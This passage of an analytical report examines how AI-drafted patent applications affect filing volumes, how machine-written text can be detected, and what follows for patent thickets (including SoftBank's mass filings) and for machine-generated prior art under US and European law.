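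The United States shows no comparable jump. *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (Squires, 2026), testimony to Congress by the office's director, reports 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, up 2 percent. In 2026 the USPTO mentioned rising application volumes as one reason for delays in sending notices of allowance, the letters that tell applicants they have succeeded, but gave no figure. The US backlog is shrinking, but that doesn't show whether filings are growing, since a backlog can shrink while filings grow if examiners work faster.

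A surge like Australia's would not appear in the US total, which excludes provisional applications. Summerfield guesses that the US office is receiving tens of thousands of machine-written applications. The United States has about 12 times as many people as Australia, so the same increase per person would mean roughly 31,000 extra provisional applications a year. That makes the guess believable, but the calculation assumes that Americans behave like Australians, and US fees and habits are different.

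In 2025 the US patent office set up a Patent Fraud Mitigation Unit, whose targets include people who submit large numbers of applications without paying the fees or intending to pursue a patent. Squires calls processing these applications a significant waste of resources. The testimony does not link them to AI, although free AI-generated text makes this kind of filing easier.

Applicants filed about 275,900 international applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) in 2025, only 0.7 percent more than in 2024, according to Filewrapper's *PCT Patent Filings* (2026). The treaty, whose members include China, Britain and the other main European countries, lets an inventor file one application and decide later which countries to pursue. Applicants usually file a PCT application up to a year after their first national one, so many of the 2025 filings cover inventions from 2024, before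 the self-filing surge.

| Where | What the figure counts | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Provisionals | 6,867 in 2025 | +58% |
| Australia | Standard applications | 30,327 in 2025 | −0.4% |
| New Zealand | Provisionals | 745 in 2025 | +79% |
| New Zealand | Standard applications | 5,538 in 2025 | −4.4% |
| South Africa | Self-filed provisionals | 205 in January 2026 | Four to five times the old monthly level |
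| Japan | All applications | More than 82,000 in December 2025 | +17% for the year |
| United States | New applications, without provisionals | 475,233 in fiscal 2025 | +2% |
| International | PCT applications | About 275,900 in 2025 | +0.7% |

The share of machine-written applications could be large and growing even in a country where total filings are flat. A firm that uses AI to write the same 500 applications in half the time does not add to the total.

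Counts of AI patents measure how many inventions involve AI technology, regardless of whether applicants used AI to write the applications. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* counts more than 435,000 newly published patent families on AI in 2025. About 8.7 percent of them concerned generative AI, up from 6.1 percent in 2023.

### Detecting machine-written patents

Since US applicants need not disclose their use of AI, as Steptoe notes, researchers have to look for traces in the text.

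One approach judges each document separately. DetectGPT, a well-known method, exploits a language model's tendency to produce wording to which it assigns a high probability. Slightly rewording a machine-written sentence usually lowers that probability, while rewording a human-written sentence could raise or lower it. This works best with access to the model that wrote the text, which an outsider rarely has. Other detectors, such as Pangram, are trained on large sets of human and machine examples. A third option is watermarking, in which the AI company hides a statistical signal in everything its model writes, but this requires the company's cooperation.

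Detectors of machine-written text are not reliable enough to accuse a particular applicant. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy", as *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts. When humans write most of the documents, even a fairly good detector can be wrong about many of those it flags. Suppose 5 percent of 30,000 applications are machine-written, and a detector catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the human-written ones. It would flag 1,200 machine-written applications and 1,425 human-written ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

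Estimating the machine-written share of a whole collection is easier, because the errors can be measured and subtracted. If the detector flags a fraction *p* of all documents, catches a fraction *s* of machine texts and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human texts, the true machine-written share is:

share = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

In the example, the detector flags 2,625 of 30,000 applications, or 8.75 percent. The formula gives (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 5 percent, which matches the true share. Researchers could measure *f* on patents from before ChatGPT, because nearly every flag on those would be a mistake.

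More sophisticated versions measure how often each word appears and estimate the mix of human and machine writing that best fits those frequencies. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reports that this method, applied to peer reviews at AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release, estimated that a model had substantially modified 6.5 to 16.9 percent of the text. Another study found that AI-assisted writing in United Nations press releases rose from 3 percent in early 2023 to more than 13 percent by late 2024. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI* that such estimates are probably too low because the method misses text that people have heavily edited.

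Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, used a simpler method that would be easy to copy, counting papers that contained at least two of eight words that chatbots overuse, including "crucial", "pivotal" and "additionally". From 2017 to 2022, the frequency of such papers never grew by more than 11.5 percent in a year. Two more years of growth at that maximum rate would have produced about 849,000 such papers in 2024, but there were 1,580,000. The surplus of 731,000 was about 12 percent of all papers published that year. Gray found no surplus of papers containing two of the words "red", "blue" and "yellow", which there is no reason to expect chatbots to overuse.

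Nobody seems to have published an estimate like this for patents. The closest work is *A statistical approach of distinguishing patent abstracts* (2026), which compares 500 Taiwanese abstracts from 2020 with abstracts that ChatGPT wrote under controlled conditions. The comparison could help build a detector, but it doesn't measure how many applicants use AI. Abstracts may also be a poor place to look for AI use, because when Gray searched only titles and abstracts for the same pairs of words, the surplus fell from 12 percent to 1.4 percent.

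A detector trained on ordinary prose could misclassify patent applications, because they are full of stock phrases, attorneys reuse whole paragraphs from earlier cases, and many are translations. The marker words would also need rechecking, because careful attorneys avoid calling any feature "crucial" in case a court uses the word to narrow the patent. A sudden rise in "crucial" might therefore help identify amateurs using chatbots, but not law firms using specialised tools. Markers also become less reliable once they are well known. In 2024, after several had become famous, researchers stopped using them in scientific papers.

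*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, over a panel of government documents from two countries. A similar study of patent applications seems workable. It could follow the same technical fields from 2018 onwards, with separate results for self-filers and attorneys, to see when the two groups' results diverge.

The main obstacle is that applications aren't published until about 18 months after the earliest filing date. If the cup inventor filed a machine-written provisional in March 2025 and a standard application a year later, the public could read the application from around September 2026. If she filed the provisional in December 2025, that date would move to about June 2027. If she gave up after the provisional, the text would probably never appear, because the US office keeps provisionals sealed even after they expire, unless a later public application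 relies on them (Rapacke Law Group, *Are Provisional Patents Public If You Never Convert Them?*).

In December 2025, Summerfield looked for published Australian standard applications from the previous year that seemed to be AI-drafted and found none. It was too early for that result to mean much, since most of the self-filed applications were still secret. Later searches will miss most of the worst drafts, because the applications that become public will come from the more determined applicants, some of whom will have paid an attorney to rewrite the machine's draft. Only patent offices can read every application, so an office that ran a detector on its own files could answer the question much sooner than any outsider.

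### How many provisionals become full applications?

An abandoned provisional takes up almost none of an examiner's time. The effect on examination depends on how many of the 2,524 extra Australian provisionals lead to standard applications:

| Share that go on | Extra standard applications | Increase over the 2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 252 | 0.8% |
| 25% | 631 | 2.1% |
| 50% | 1,262 | 4.2% |

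Past behaviour points to the top row. Summerfield's *What IP Australia Does Not Tell You* (Patentology, 2017) examined Australian filings from May 2001 to the end of 2015. Small applicants who filed without an attorney submitted 26,297 provisional applications, but only 1,399 of their standard applications and 911 of their innovation patent applications claimed the date of an earlier provisional. These figures are the basis for the finding that over 90 percent of their provisionals were never followed up. Applicants with outside attorneys and large companies with in-house attorneys together followed up about a quarter of theirs.

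The true figure for self-filers may be somewhat higher. Summerfield sorted each application by whether an attorney had filed it, so a self-filed provisional would apparently look abandoned if the applicant then hired an attorney for the standard application. The count also leaves out people who went on to file only overseas. These gaps could matter more now, because Summerfield has heard of attorneys getting enquiries from people who need help with the next step after filing their own provisional.

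However, many standard applications never reach an examiner. Australia examines an application only if the applicant asks. Of the self-filers' standard applications that lapsed, 34 percent lapsed because nobody requested examination and another 17 percent because nobody paid the application fee. Together, these made up about two-fifths of all self-filers' standard applications. If the new applicants behave the same way, 252 extra applications would give examiners only about 150 more cases.

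Few of those cases would end in a patent. Self-filers had claims accepted in 22.6 percent of their standard applications, compared with 53.2 percent for the other group. Part of the gap must come from weaker inventions, since people with a promising product are more willing to pay for an attorney.

There are good reasons to expect a larger share of provisionals to lead to full applications this time. An inventor could already write a rough provisional herself, but a year later she needed proper claims and a full specification, and she often gave up when she saw what an attorney would charge. AI can now write those documents and draft replies to the examiner. Summerfield expects the companies among the new filers to continue more often than self-filers did in the past, because some seem to have real commercial plans. Mondaq's *Latest Statistics in the 2025 IP Australia Intellectual Property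 Report* (2025) also notes that Australian applicants in general had become more likely to convert their provisionals over the previous decade. But the number of provisionals was falling during that period, and the people who stopped filing may have been the least serious applicants, many of whose kind arrived in the 2025 surge.

Some new self-filers skip the provisional application and start with the more expensive standard one, and the table above doesn't count them. Self-filers submitted 559 standard applications in Australia from January to October 2025, 50 percent more than in the same months of 2024, and most of these did not rely on any earlier filing. They were still only about 2.5 percent of all standard applications.

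National rules also make a difference. In South Africa, a registered patent attorney must sign the complete specification, so a self-filer has to pay one before going further. Australia has no such requirement, so a self-filer with a chatbot can continue alone.

Summerfield expects most of the new individual applicants to give up, as earlier ones did, and for now that seems more likely than not. The 12-month deadline has passed for nearly all who filed in 2025. The deadlines for Nuwey's 158 provisionals fall between 12 and 31 December 2026.

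## Could machine-written applications create patent thickets?

Mark Summerfield warned on Patentology that big, experienced applicants may strain patent offices more than amateurs do, by using AI to surround a core invention with applications. A large company can afford to pursue far more applications than a self-filer can, and cheap drafting removes one of the main costs of building a thicket. The best-documented mass filing that looks AI-written comes from the Japanese technology group SoftBank, though nobody has shown that it was.

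### How narrow patents become a barrier

The economist Carl Shapiro gave the standard account of thickets in *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (2001). He worried that any one of the many patent owners could block a new product, even if every patent was narrow.

Suppose a rival of the cup inventor wants to sell a flask whose lid opens by itself, and dozens of patents cover parts of such lids. The rival first has to find those patents and compare its flask with their claims, which lawyers call a freedom-to-operate search. If a claim covers the flask, the rival can try to design around it, perhaps by replacing the bimetal strip with a wax plug, but another patent may cover the wax plug. Even if each patent is narrow, enough of them can block all the good designs.

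A company that has to pay royalties to several patent owners tends to pay more in total than it would to a single owner. Shapiro traced this result to the French economist Augustin Cournot, who showed in 1838 that separate monopolists in copper and zinc would together charge brass makers more than a single company that owned both would.

For a simple version, say that a flask costs $10 to make, competition keeps its price at that cost plus royalties, and buyers take 1,000 × (30 − price) flasks a year. If there are *n* owners, and each sets the royalty that earns it the most given what the others charge, then:

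royalty per owner = $20 ÷ (*n* + 1)

| Patent owners | Royalty to each | Total royalty per flask | Price | Flasks sold | Income of all owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $20 | 10,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $4 | $16 | $26 | 4,000 | $64,000 |
| 9 | $2 | $18 | $28 | 2,000 | $36,000 |

An owner that raises its royalty reduces everyone's sales but only cares about its own. With nine owners, buyers pay $8 more per flask than with one, and the owners together earn about a third as much as a single owner would. The result depends on the number of owners, not the number of patents, so a single company with 300 patents would still charge $10. When one company builds the whole thicket, the harm comes from the cost of searching, the blocked designs and the threat of a lawsuit.

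That threat gets worse once the rival has invested. Before the rival buys moulds, switching to an unpatented lid might cost it $5,000 in design time, so it would refuse to pay more than that for a licence. Once the rival has spent $200,000 on moulds, the patent owner can demand close to that much. Economists call this hold-up, and Shapiro thought it especially dangerous when a patent issues after companies have committed to a design. This can easily happen, because applications start out secret and their claims can change until the patent is granted.

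Companies can deal with a patent thicket through cross-licences or patent pools. In a cross-licence, two companies let each other use their patents. This suits established companies better than newcomers, who have few patents to trade. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents as a package at one price, which avoids the problem in the table.

### Do thickets keep companies out?

In *Entry and Patenting in the Software Industry* (2011), Iain Cockburn and Megan MacGarvie studied the markets for 27 kinds of software product from 1990 to 2004. When the number of patents relevant to a market rose by 10 percent, companies' rate of entry fell by 3 to 8 percent. Companies with relevant patent applications of their own were more likely to enter, so a newcomer may be able to offset part of the effect by filing.

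If these figures could be extrapolated, ten times as many patents would cut entry by 50 to 84 percent, but an increase that large is far outside the range of the data. Patents on 100 machine-written variants of one lid would also probably deter fewer companies than patents on 100 separate inventions.

Bronwyn Hall, Christian Helmers and Georg von Graevenitz found a similar pattern among British companies in *Technology Entry in the Presence of Patent Thickets* (2021). They measured thickets by counting groups of three companies in which each held patents that stood in the way of the other two. Fewer companies filed their first patent in fields where these groups were common, even after allowing for how complex and promising the technology was.

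Both studies are correlational, and something else about crowded fields might put newcomers off. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015), by Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman, provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. The US appeals court for patents assigns judges more or less at random, and some judges strike down more patents than others. When a patent was struck down, later patents cited it about 50 percent more often on average, a sign that more people were building on the idea. The effect was concentrated in fields such as computing and electronics, and came mainly from small companies building on patents that large ones had lost. This suggests that big companies' patents hold back smaller innovators, at least in those fields.

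The evidence on royalties is more reassuring. *The Smartphone Royalty Stack* (2014), by Ann Armstrong, Joseph Mueller and Timothy Syrett, estimated that patent owners might demand more than $120 in royalties on a $400 phone. *An Estimate of the Average Cumulative Royalty Yield in the World Mobile Phone Industry* (2018), by Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Lew Zaretzki, estimated that phone makers actually paid a little over 3 percent of the phones' value. But phone makers are large companies with patents to trade, and a small flask maker could not expect to bargain as well.

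### How AI changes the economics

The most obvious change is that inventors could try to patent more variants of an idea. The 36 claim sets that a machine could derive from the cup inventor's one idea include the wax plug and the shape-changing spring, which a rival would turn to when designing around the original strip. An attorney charging by the hour would advise patenting only the two or three best variants. When a machine draft costs $20, official fees are the only strong reason to file so few.

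Companies have to file variants quickly because a patent office can eventually cite a company's own published application against its later ones. A person drafting by hand may finish a few variants before the first is published, while a machine can write all 36 in a day.

AI also makes continuations more useful against competitors. Suppose the inventor still has a continuation pending when the rival's flask goes on sale. She can buy the flask, describe it to an AI system and ask for claims that cover it. The law allows this if her original specification supports the new claims and the prior art does not defeat them. Attorneys have long done this by hand for valuable products, but AI can now also pad the original specification with dozens of alternative versions of the invention, which give her more material for claims against products that don't exist yet.

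Patent owners must also spend time and money to find out who is infringing. Mark Lemley argued in *Ignoring Patents* (2008) that many technology companies ignore other people's patents. They get away with it partly because of the effort and expense of detection. An AI system that reads every new product manual and compares it with a company's patent claims would make infringement harder to hide.

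The same tools help the flask maker. A model that lists 36 ways to build the lid can also search for the ones that nobody has patented, or find an old catalogue that defeats a rival's claim. The flask maker can use a good design-around immediately, whereas the inventor has to wait for a patent office to grant her a patent before she benefits.

### The cost of screening 300 patents, and 3,000

Patent searching is becoming easier to automate, but people still need to check the quality of the output, as Andō (安藤, 2025) stresses in *生成AIが変革する特許調査支援の最前線*, an article on generative AI in patent searches. How far automation offsets a larger thicket depends on which part of the work AI can do.

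Suppose the flask maker has 300 relevant patents to screen. An attorney spends 20 minutes on each, comparing the main claims with the flask. About 5 percent look dangerous, and each of those needs five hours of close analysis. The attorney costs $286 an hour, as in the earlier drafting example. In the second row of the table, AI ranks all the patents for $0.50 each and the attorney reads only the top 10 percent. In the third row, AI also prepares the close analysis, which cuts the attorney's time on each dangerous patent to one hour.

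| Method | 300 patents | 3,000 patents |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney alone | 175 hours, about $50,000 | 1,750 hours, about $500,000 |
| AI ranks the patents | 85 hours, about $24,000 | 850 hours, about $245,000 |
| AI ranks them and prepares the analysis | 25 hours, about $7,300 | 250 hours, about $73,000 |

Using AI just to rank the patents cuts the bill by only half, because most of the remaining time goes on the dangerous ones. If AI can also do most of the close analysis, screening 3,000 patents costs only about 50 percent more than screening 300 did without AI. The larger search might cost even less than that, since many of the extra patents would be near-copies that one argument could address.

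The company would still face more risk. If the ranking wrongly discards 2 percent of the dangerous patents, it will miss three of the 150 in the larger thicket, and one may be enough for a lawsuit. No search can find applications that are still secret. In *소프트뱅크의 특허 폭탄, AI 시대 새로운 전쟁이 시작됐다*, an opinion piece on SoftBank's "patent bomb", the Korean adjunct professor Park (박, 2026) therefore advises companies to replace the traditional check before launch with continuous monitoring from early development. Even after a perfect search, the flask maker would still have to redesign the flask, pay a royalty or challenge the patents in its way.

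### SoftBank's thousands of applications

SoftBank's businesses include a mobile network in Japan, and it is one of the largest investors in OpenAI. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts 2,985 patent families on generative AI for the company, more than for any other owner. Tencent, in second place with 2,702, built up most of its collection before 2024. SoftBank filed nearly all of its families in 2023 and moved into first place when they were published in 2025. Alphabet had 1,083, while OpenAI had only 35 patent filings as of late 2025.

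These filings greatly increased Japan's national total. Inventors there had 398 generative-AI patent families published in 2023 and 3,835 in 2025, but the 2025 figure would have been around 860 without SoftBank. WIPO links the company's rise to its heavy investment in AI and does not discuss how the applications were drafted.

Generative AI is only part of what SoftBank filed. The Japan Patent Office's *令和７年度簡易型技術動向調査「ビジネス関連発明」調査報告書*, a survey of inventions that use computing to carry out a business method, counts 10,458 SoftBank applications in Japan from 2015 to 2023. Hitachi came second with 2,620. SoftBank filed 1,141 of its applications from 2015 to 2019 and 9,317 from 2020 to 2023. SoftBank's total across all technologies must be higher, because the survey covers only one category.

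SoftBank may account for most of the 2023 jump in Japan's applications in this category, from 9,620 to 17,122, which the Japan Patent Office attributes to the spread of generative AI. The survey doesn't break down SoftBank's filings by year, but if the company kept to its old pace of about 230 a year through 2022, it filed around 8,600 in 2023, half of Japan's total. The real number is probably somewhat lower, since 8,600 would mean that everyone else's filings fell by about 10 percent that year.

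SoftBank's filings certainly look automated. JPAA's *AI-Related Inventions in Japan* (2025), a poster from the Japanese patent attorneys' association, notes that more than 3,500 of the company's AI-related applications came out in April 2025 alone. They covered telecoms, self-driving cars, energy, healthcare and the metaverse, and many of the inventions followed the same outline, in which a system automatically extracts a problem and generates a solution. At the traditional 30 to 40 hours per draft, 8,600 applications would have kept 160 to 215 people busy for a year. SoftBank could afford that, and people can also reuse templates, but automated drafting is the simpler explanation.

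Park treats SoftBank as an example of AI changing how applications are produced, and Summerfield repeated reports that AI was probably a factor, but neither offers direct evidence. SoftBank's *Protecting Intellectual Property and Brands* describes the company's patent work, including about 670 patents on flying communications platforms, but doesn't mention the mass filing. No source establishes that AI drafted these applications. If it did, the drafts probably came from GPT-4 or something weaker, since applications published in April 2025 would normally have been filed around October 2023.

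Many people may have contributed the ideas, even if a machine wrote the text. SoftBank (2025) describes a group-wide contest for employees to find uses for generative AI. The rules of another SoftBank contest, for students, allow the group's patent staff to file applications on the entries. The student contest took place in 2025, so it can't explain the 2023 filings, but it shows one way to collect many patentable ideas.

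The company's intentions are just as unclear. Park thinks it must have licensing or sale in mind, but also guesses that many of the applications are defensive publications. A defensive filer has little reason to pay for examination, so the number of examination requests would help show how many of the applications are defensive.

In Japan, applicants have three years from filing to request examination. No public count of SoftBank's requests seems to exist, and Japan Patent Office's *JPO Status Report 2026* (2026) gives yearly numbers only for all applicants combined. The business-method survey provides indirect evidence. By late August 2025, examiners had granted or refused 49 percent of the applications filed in 2022, but only 21 percent of those filed in 2023. If SoftBank filed half of the 2023 group and had received almost no decisions, the figure for everyone else would be about 43 percent,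 which is plausible for applications a year younger. That would mean SoftBank had requested few examinations by then or its cases were still in the queue. The deadline for requesting examination of the last 2023 applications is the end of December 2026, after which anyone could count the requests from public records.

For now, any thicket is mostly in Japan. According to the survey, SoftBank had 9,686 business-method patent families from 2020 to 2023, the third-largest number in the world. But it isn't in the top ten for families that extend beyond one country, and the tenth-ranked applicant had only 587 of those. So SoftBank sought protection abroad for at most about 6 percent of its families, although the data for the last two years are incomplete. A flask maker that sells only in Germany could ignore nearly all the rest.

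### Would fees, refusals and legal costs stop a rich filer?

Fees are a serious obstacle for an individual, but much less so for a large company. A large company pays $17,760 in official US fees for a patent it maintains for the full term, so a thicket of 300 patents costs about $5.3 million and one of 3,000 about $53 million. A company defending a product worth billions could pay either amount, and it can save money by dropping useless patents before the larger maintenance fees fall due.

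A company can create uncertainty for its competitors just by filing applications, which costs far less than having them examined. When SoftBank filed, Japan charged ¥14,000 per application, so 8,600 would have cost about ¥120 million, or less than $1 million. Examination fees for all of them, at ten claims each, would have added roughly $10 million. A company can delay paying for examination for up to three years, while its competitors wonder which claims it will end up with.

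Refusals are a better safeguard against patent thickets. Applications for business-method patents surged in Japan in 2000, after a US court ruling made such patents fashionable. According to the Japan Patent Office, applicants filed 11,540 that year. Examiners granted 834, or about 7 percent, and refused 5,563. The rest never reached a decision.

Examiners may not reject as many applications this time. They now grant more than 80 percent of the business-method applications that they decide, compared with 13 percent of those from 2000. Some of the increase is probably because applicants have learned what the office will accept. The latest figures also over-represent applicants who were confident enough to request examination early. Still, a large number of variant applications would be far less harmful if examiners rejected nine in ten than if they rejected two in ten.

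The cost of litigation discourages many patent owners from suing. Lemley and Shapiro estimated in *Probabilistic Patents* (2005) that about 1.5 percent of US patents are ever litigated and 0.1 percent reach trial. A case can cost each side millions of dollars, so it makes no sense to enforce a doubtful patent against a company that sells 2,000 flasks a year.

But a rich patent owner may not need to sue. If defending a case would cost the flask maker $3 million, it might pay $100,000 for a licence to a patent it believes is invalid. Even if it spent heavily and defeated that patent, it could still face 299 others.

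The US patent office offers a cheaper way to challenge a patent, called inter partes review, but challengers can no longer rely on being granted a review. Park explains that since 2025 the office has had a separate process for refusing these reviews at its discretion. The office may consider a parallel lawsuit, how settled expectations about the patent have become, and the parties' manufacturing or investment in the United States.

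Defensive pools address the different danger of lawsuits from companies that make their money mainly by suing over patents. The biggest is LOT Network, a non-profit that has more than 6,300 members and protects over 6 million patent assets, according to Park. If a member's patent ends up with such a company, the other members automatically get a licence (LOT stands for "license on transfer"). This would be valuable if a member built a huge portfolio with AI and later sold it to one of these companies. But members can still sue each other over patents they keep, and owners who never join aren't bound. Another organisation, Unified Patents, challenges patents held by the same kind of company, so it is also of little use against a rich manufacturer or telecoms group.

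Park also recommends negotiating cross-licences early, before one company's portfolio becomes overwhelming. The flask maker would need patents of its own to trade, and AI has made those cheaper to draft too. If many small companies build portfolios for this reason, each will have a stronger position against a company like SoftBank, but the next newcomer will have to deal with more patent owners, and the royalties owed to them may add up.

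## Can machine-generated publications stop others from getting patents?

A coherent machine-written description of an invention can probably stop anyone from patenting that invention later, because neither US nor European law requires prior art to have a human author. The best-known project has published millions of random combinations of patent phrases, but these probably can't block later patents.

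Ordinary defensive publication is decades old. Suppose the cup inventor patents her bimetal strip but decides that a version with a wax plug isn't worth the fees. If she publishes a description of the wax plug, other companies can copy it, but nobody who applies later can patent it and keep her from using it. A service called Research Disclosure has published such descriptions since 1960. *Patents in an Era of Infinite Monkeys and Artificial Intelligence* (Hattenbach and Glucoft, 2015) reports that IBM has used the service so heavily that the company got its own section there. IBM's descriptions have drawn thousands of citations and forced competitors to narrow their claims.

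### Cloem and All Prior Art

Hattenbach and Glucoft, both patent litigators, wrote about a French company called Cloem, whose software generated variants of existing patent claims. It could replace a term with a narrower one ("mug" for "cup"), the name of a part ("hinge" for "lid") or an opposite ("closes" for "opens"), and it could add or delete phrases. One set of claims could yield tens of thousands of others, many of them nonsense. A company could publish variants of a competitor's claims to stop the competitor from patenting improvements to its own product.

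The artist and engineer Alexander Reben started All Prior Art in 2016. On the project's page, he describes it as an attempt to publish "all possible new prior art", partly to pre-empt patent trolls, companies that demand money over trivial patents without making anything. Reben told The Daily Dot that the program takes random passages from US patents, removes references to drawings, assembles the rest into paragraphs, and gives each result a time stamp and a unique identifier.

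Nutter's *Computer Generated Prior Art* puts the program's speed at about 36,000 ideas a minute, nearly all of them gibberish. Quartz's *A clever algorithm generating millions of random ideas is turning the tables* gives an early total of 4.2 million. Schneider's *Procedurally Generated Prior Art* (2022) reports that the total had passed 570 million by March 2022. The program could have generated that many in 11 days at full speed, so it must have been idle most of the time.

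Schneider, a patent litigator, reprints one result, whose time stamp corresponds to 20 April 2016. It begins with a wearable device that has a battery in its detachable strap. The next sentences are about a test device with addressable memory, a substance that controls pests in soil, offset strips, and a way to crimp the edges of a battery case.

Reben predicted that a large institution could do this much better with deep learning and many servers. Schneider expected an improvement from GPT-3, which is now several generations old. It is unclear whether anyone has built a project of this size with a current model. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) reported that the association's technology companies knew of no special channel for AI-generated descriptions, which seemed to appear in the same places as human-written ones. If they do, a large project could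 be hard to notice.

### How much could a machine cover?

If a lid has ten components and a designer can choose from 20 options for each, there are 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion. The table shows how long All Prior Art's program would take to generate one random text for each combination, and how much it would cost to generate a coherent page about each with a language model at one cent a page (a guess).

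| Components | Combinations | Time for random text | Cost of coherent pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 13 seconds | $80 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 1.5 hours | $32,000 |
| 7 | 1.28 billion | 25 days | $12.8 million |
| 10 | 10.24 trillion | 541 years | $102 billion |

A thousand computers could generate all the random text in the bottom row in about six and a half months. Coherent pages describing every combination of lid features would cost $102 billion. Nobody will spend that much, so a publisher of coherent pages has to choose which combinations to cover. Even if all 570 million of All Prior Art's texts were about lids and none repeated another, they would cover only one combination in 18,000.

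But a publisher doesn't need the bottom row to block a patent claim. A claim with only three elements covers every product that combines them in the claimed way, whatever else the product contains. One earlier description of a ten-component lid therefore defeats the claim if those three elements are among the ten and fit together in the same way. Short, broad claims, which are often the most valuable, are the most vulnerable.

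### Could anyone have found the text?

Schneider's sample can be compared with a page that a current model might write about a wax-operated lid. The page describes a small brass capsule filled with paraffin that melts at 60°C. While the drink is hot, the melted wax expands and pushes a pin into the vent. As the drink cools, the wax hardens and shrinks, and a spring pulls the pin out. The page gives dimensions for every part. Someone posts it online in March 2026, and six months later a company that has never seen it applies for a patent on the same lid.

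In the United States, a publication can be used against a patent only if interested people with ordinary skill in the field could have found it with reasonable diligence, and the party relying on it has to show this. In 2012 the US appeals court for patents accepted an online article without evidence that any search engine had indexed it, because it had appeared in Risks Digest, a well-known forum on the dangers of computers. In 2016 the court rejected a graduate student's report on a university web page, because Groupon, which was challenging a patent, hadn't shown that any search would have led to the report.

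Schneider's sample would probably fail this test. Engineers don't read All Prior Art to keep up with their field, and someone looking for a better watch strap wouldn't think to search for soil pests. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *IPO Comments on Impact of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024) argues that huge collections of unreviewed machine text are not publicly accessible, because nobody would expect to find anything useful there. (PHOSITA is lawyers' shorthand for the skilled person.) CCIA, which is more open to machine-made prior art, also doubts that a vast, badly indexed database should count. Schneider, by contrast, saw no reason why All Prior Art's texts wouldn't qualify.

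The wax page would easily pass on an ordinary website, because a search for "cup lid wax opens when cool" would find it. If it were one of ten trillion pages on the same site, whether it passed would depend on the search tools. These tools are improving. US examiners already use AI to look for similar documents, according to USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024). The text has to be findable before the later applicant's filing date, so a description that nobody could have found in 2016 might block an application filed in 2026 if it is still online and search engines have improved enough to find it.

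European law is less demanding about where the text appears. In 2012 an appeal board of the European Patent Office ruled in case T 1553/06 that a web page counts if a public search engine could find it with keywords related to the essence of its content and it stayed online long enough for someone to read it. The wax page would pass this test too, but the sample might not, because it is hard to say what the essence of its content is.

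### Does it describe the same invention?

A claim loses its novelty only if a single document contains every element of the claim in the same arrangement. Random text mostly fails to meet this requirement. All Prior Art copies its phrases from existing patents, so the sentence about the battery strap adds nothing that an examiner couldn't already cite. Only its placement next to a sentence about addressable memory is new, and that memory belongs to the test device. A later claim to a watch with a battery in its strap and addressable memory in its body would therefore still be novel.

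The wax page describes how the capsule, pin, vent and spring work together, so a claim to that lid would not be novel. If the later applicant adds a catch that keeps the lid shut in a bag, the claim becomes novel again, but the examiner could still reject it as obvious by combining the wax page with an old flask that has such a catch.

A publisher who saves money by listing all 200 options on one page and stating that any combination will work usually hasn't disclosed each combination. In Europe, a combination is generally still new if reaching it means picking one item from each of two or more long lists. In the US, the page generally discloses a particular combination only if a skilled reader would immediately envisage it, which is unlikely with ten trillion to choose from.

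### Would it work, and who has to prove it?

A publication destroys novelty only if it enables a skilled person to make what it describes. Hattenbach and Glucoft illustrate enablement with the 1895 case over the light bulb. Edison's rivals had claimed any "fibrous or textile material" as a filament, but had used only carbonised paper and wood. The Supreme Court held their patent invalid because readers would have had to experiment at length to find which other fibres worked.

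Nobody could build anything from Schneider's sample as a whole. Cloem's texts were slightly better, but they were claims without a specification. The wax page gives the materials, the dimensions and the order of events, and a competent lid maker could probably build the lid after a little routine testing. Hattenbach and Glucoft predicted in 2015 that machines would eventually write complete specifications, and current models do. As the descriptions improve, it becomes harder to dismiss all machine-made text on the ground that it teaches nothing.

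Better writing also makes mistakes more expensive to expose, because US examiners can presume that a published description works unless the applicant proves otherwise. The appeals court confirmed this in *In re Antor Media* (2012), and a year later, in *In re Morsa*, it added that an applicant doesn't need expert evidence when the text is plainly inadequate. The applicant could rebut Schneider's sample in a sentence. But if the wax doesn't expand enough to move the pin, that isn't obvious from reading the wax page, so the applicant may have to build the lid or pay an expert. The page cost a cent, but ten hours of attorney time to answer it would cost about $2,900 at the rate used earlier.

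In the United States, an examiner may still be able to use a machine-generated publication after an applicant has successfully rebutted it. A description of a device that doesn't work is still prior art for whatever it does teach, and an examiner can combine it with other documents to show that a claim is obvious. The main restriction is that the publication must come from the inventor's field or be reasonably pertinent to the problem. Hattenbach and Glucoft thought this might exclude machine-made claims that software produced by replacing terms with their opposites or by moving the original claim to a different technical field.

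*USPTO*, the response of Britain's institute of patent attorneys (CIPA) to a US consultation, explains that European examiners instead weigh the evidence freely, and that errors can keep a document out of the prior art altogether if they prevent a skilled person from carrying out what it describes. CIPA suggests that the US reconsider its presumption, so that an examiner could still presume that a text works unless it appears inadequate on its face.

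Mass publication may do the most harm in chemistry. A computer can list millions of new molecules, and a skilled chemist could make many of them by standard methods. Under US law, the list doesn't have to give a use for a molecule to block a later patent on it. A researcher who later discovers that one of the molecules treats a disease might still patent the treatment, but not the molecule, which is usually the more valuable patent. AUTM (2024), an association of people who license university inventions, objects to the mass publication of molecules with no known use.

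### Does it matter if nobody understood the text?

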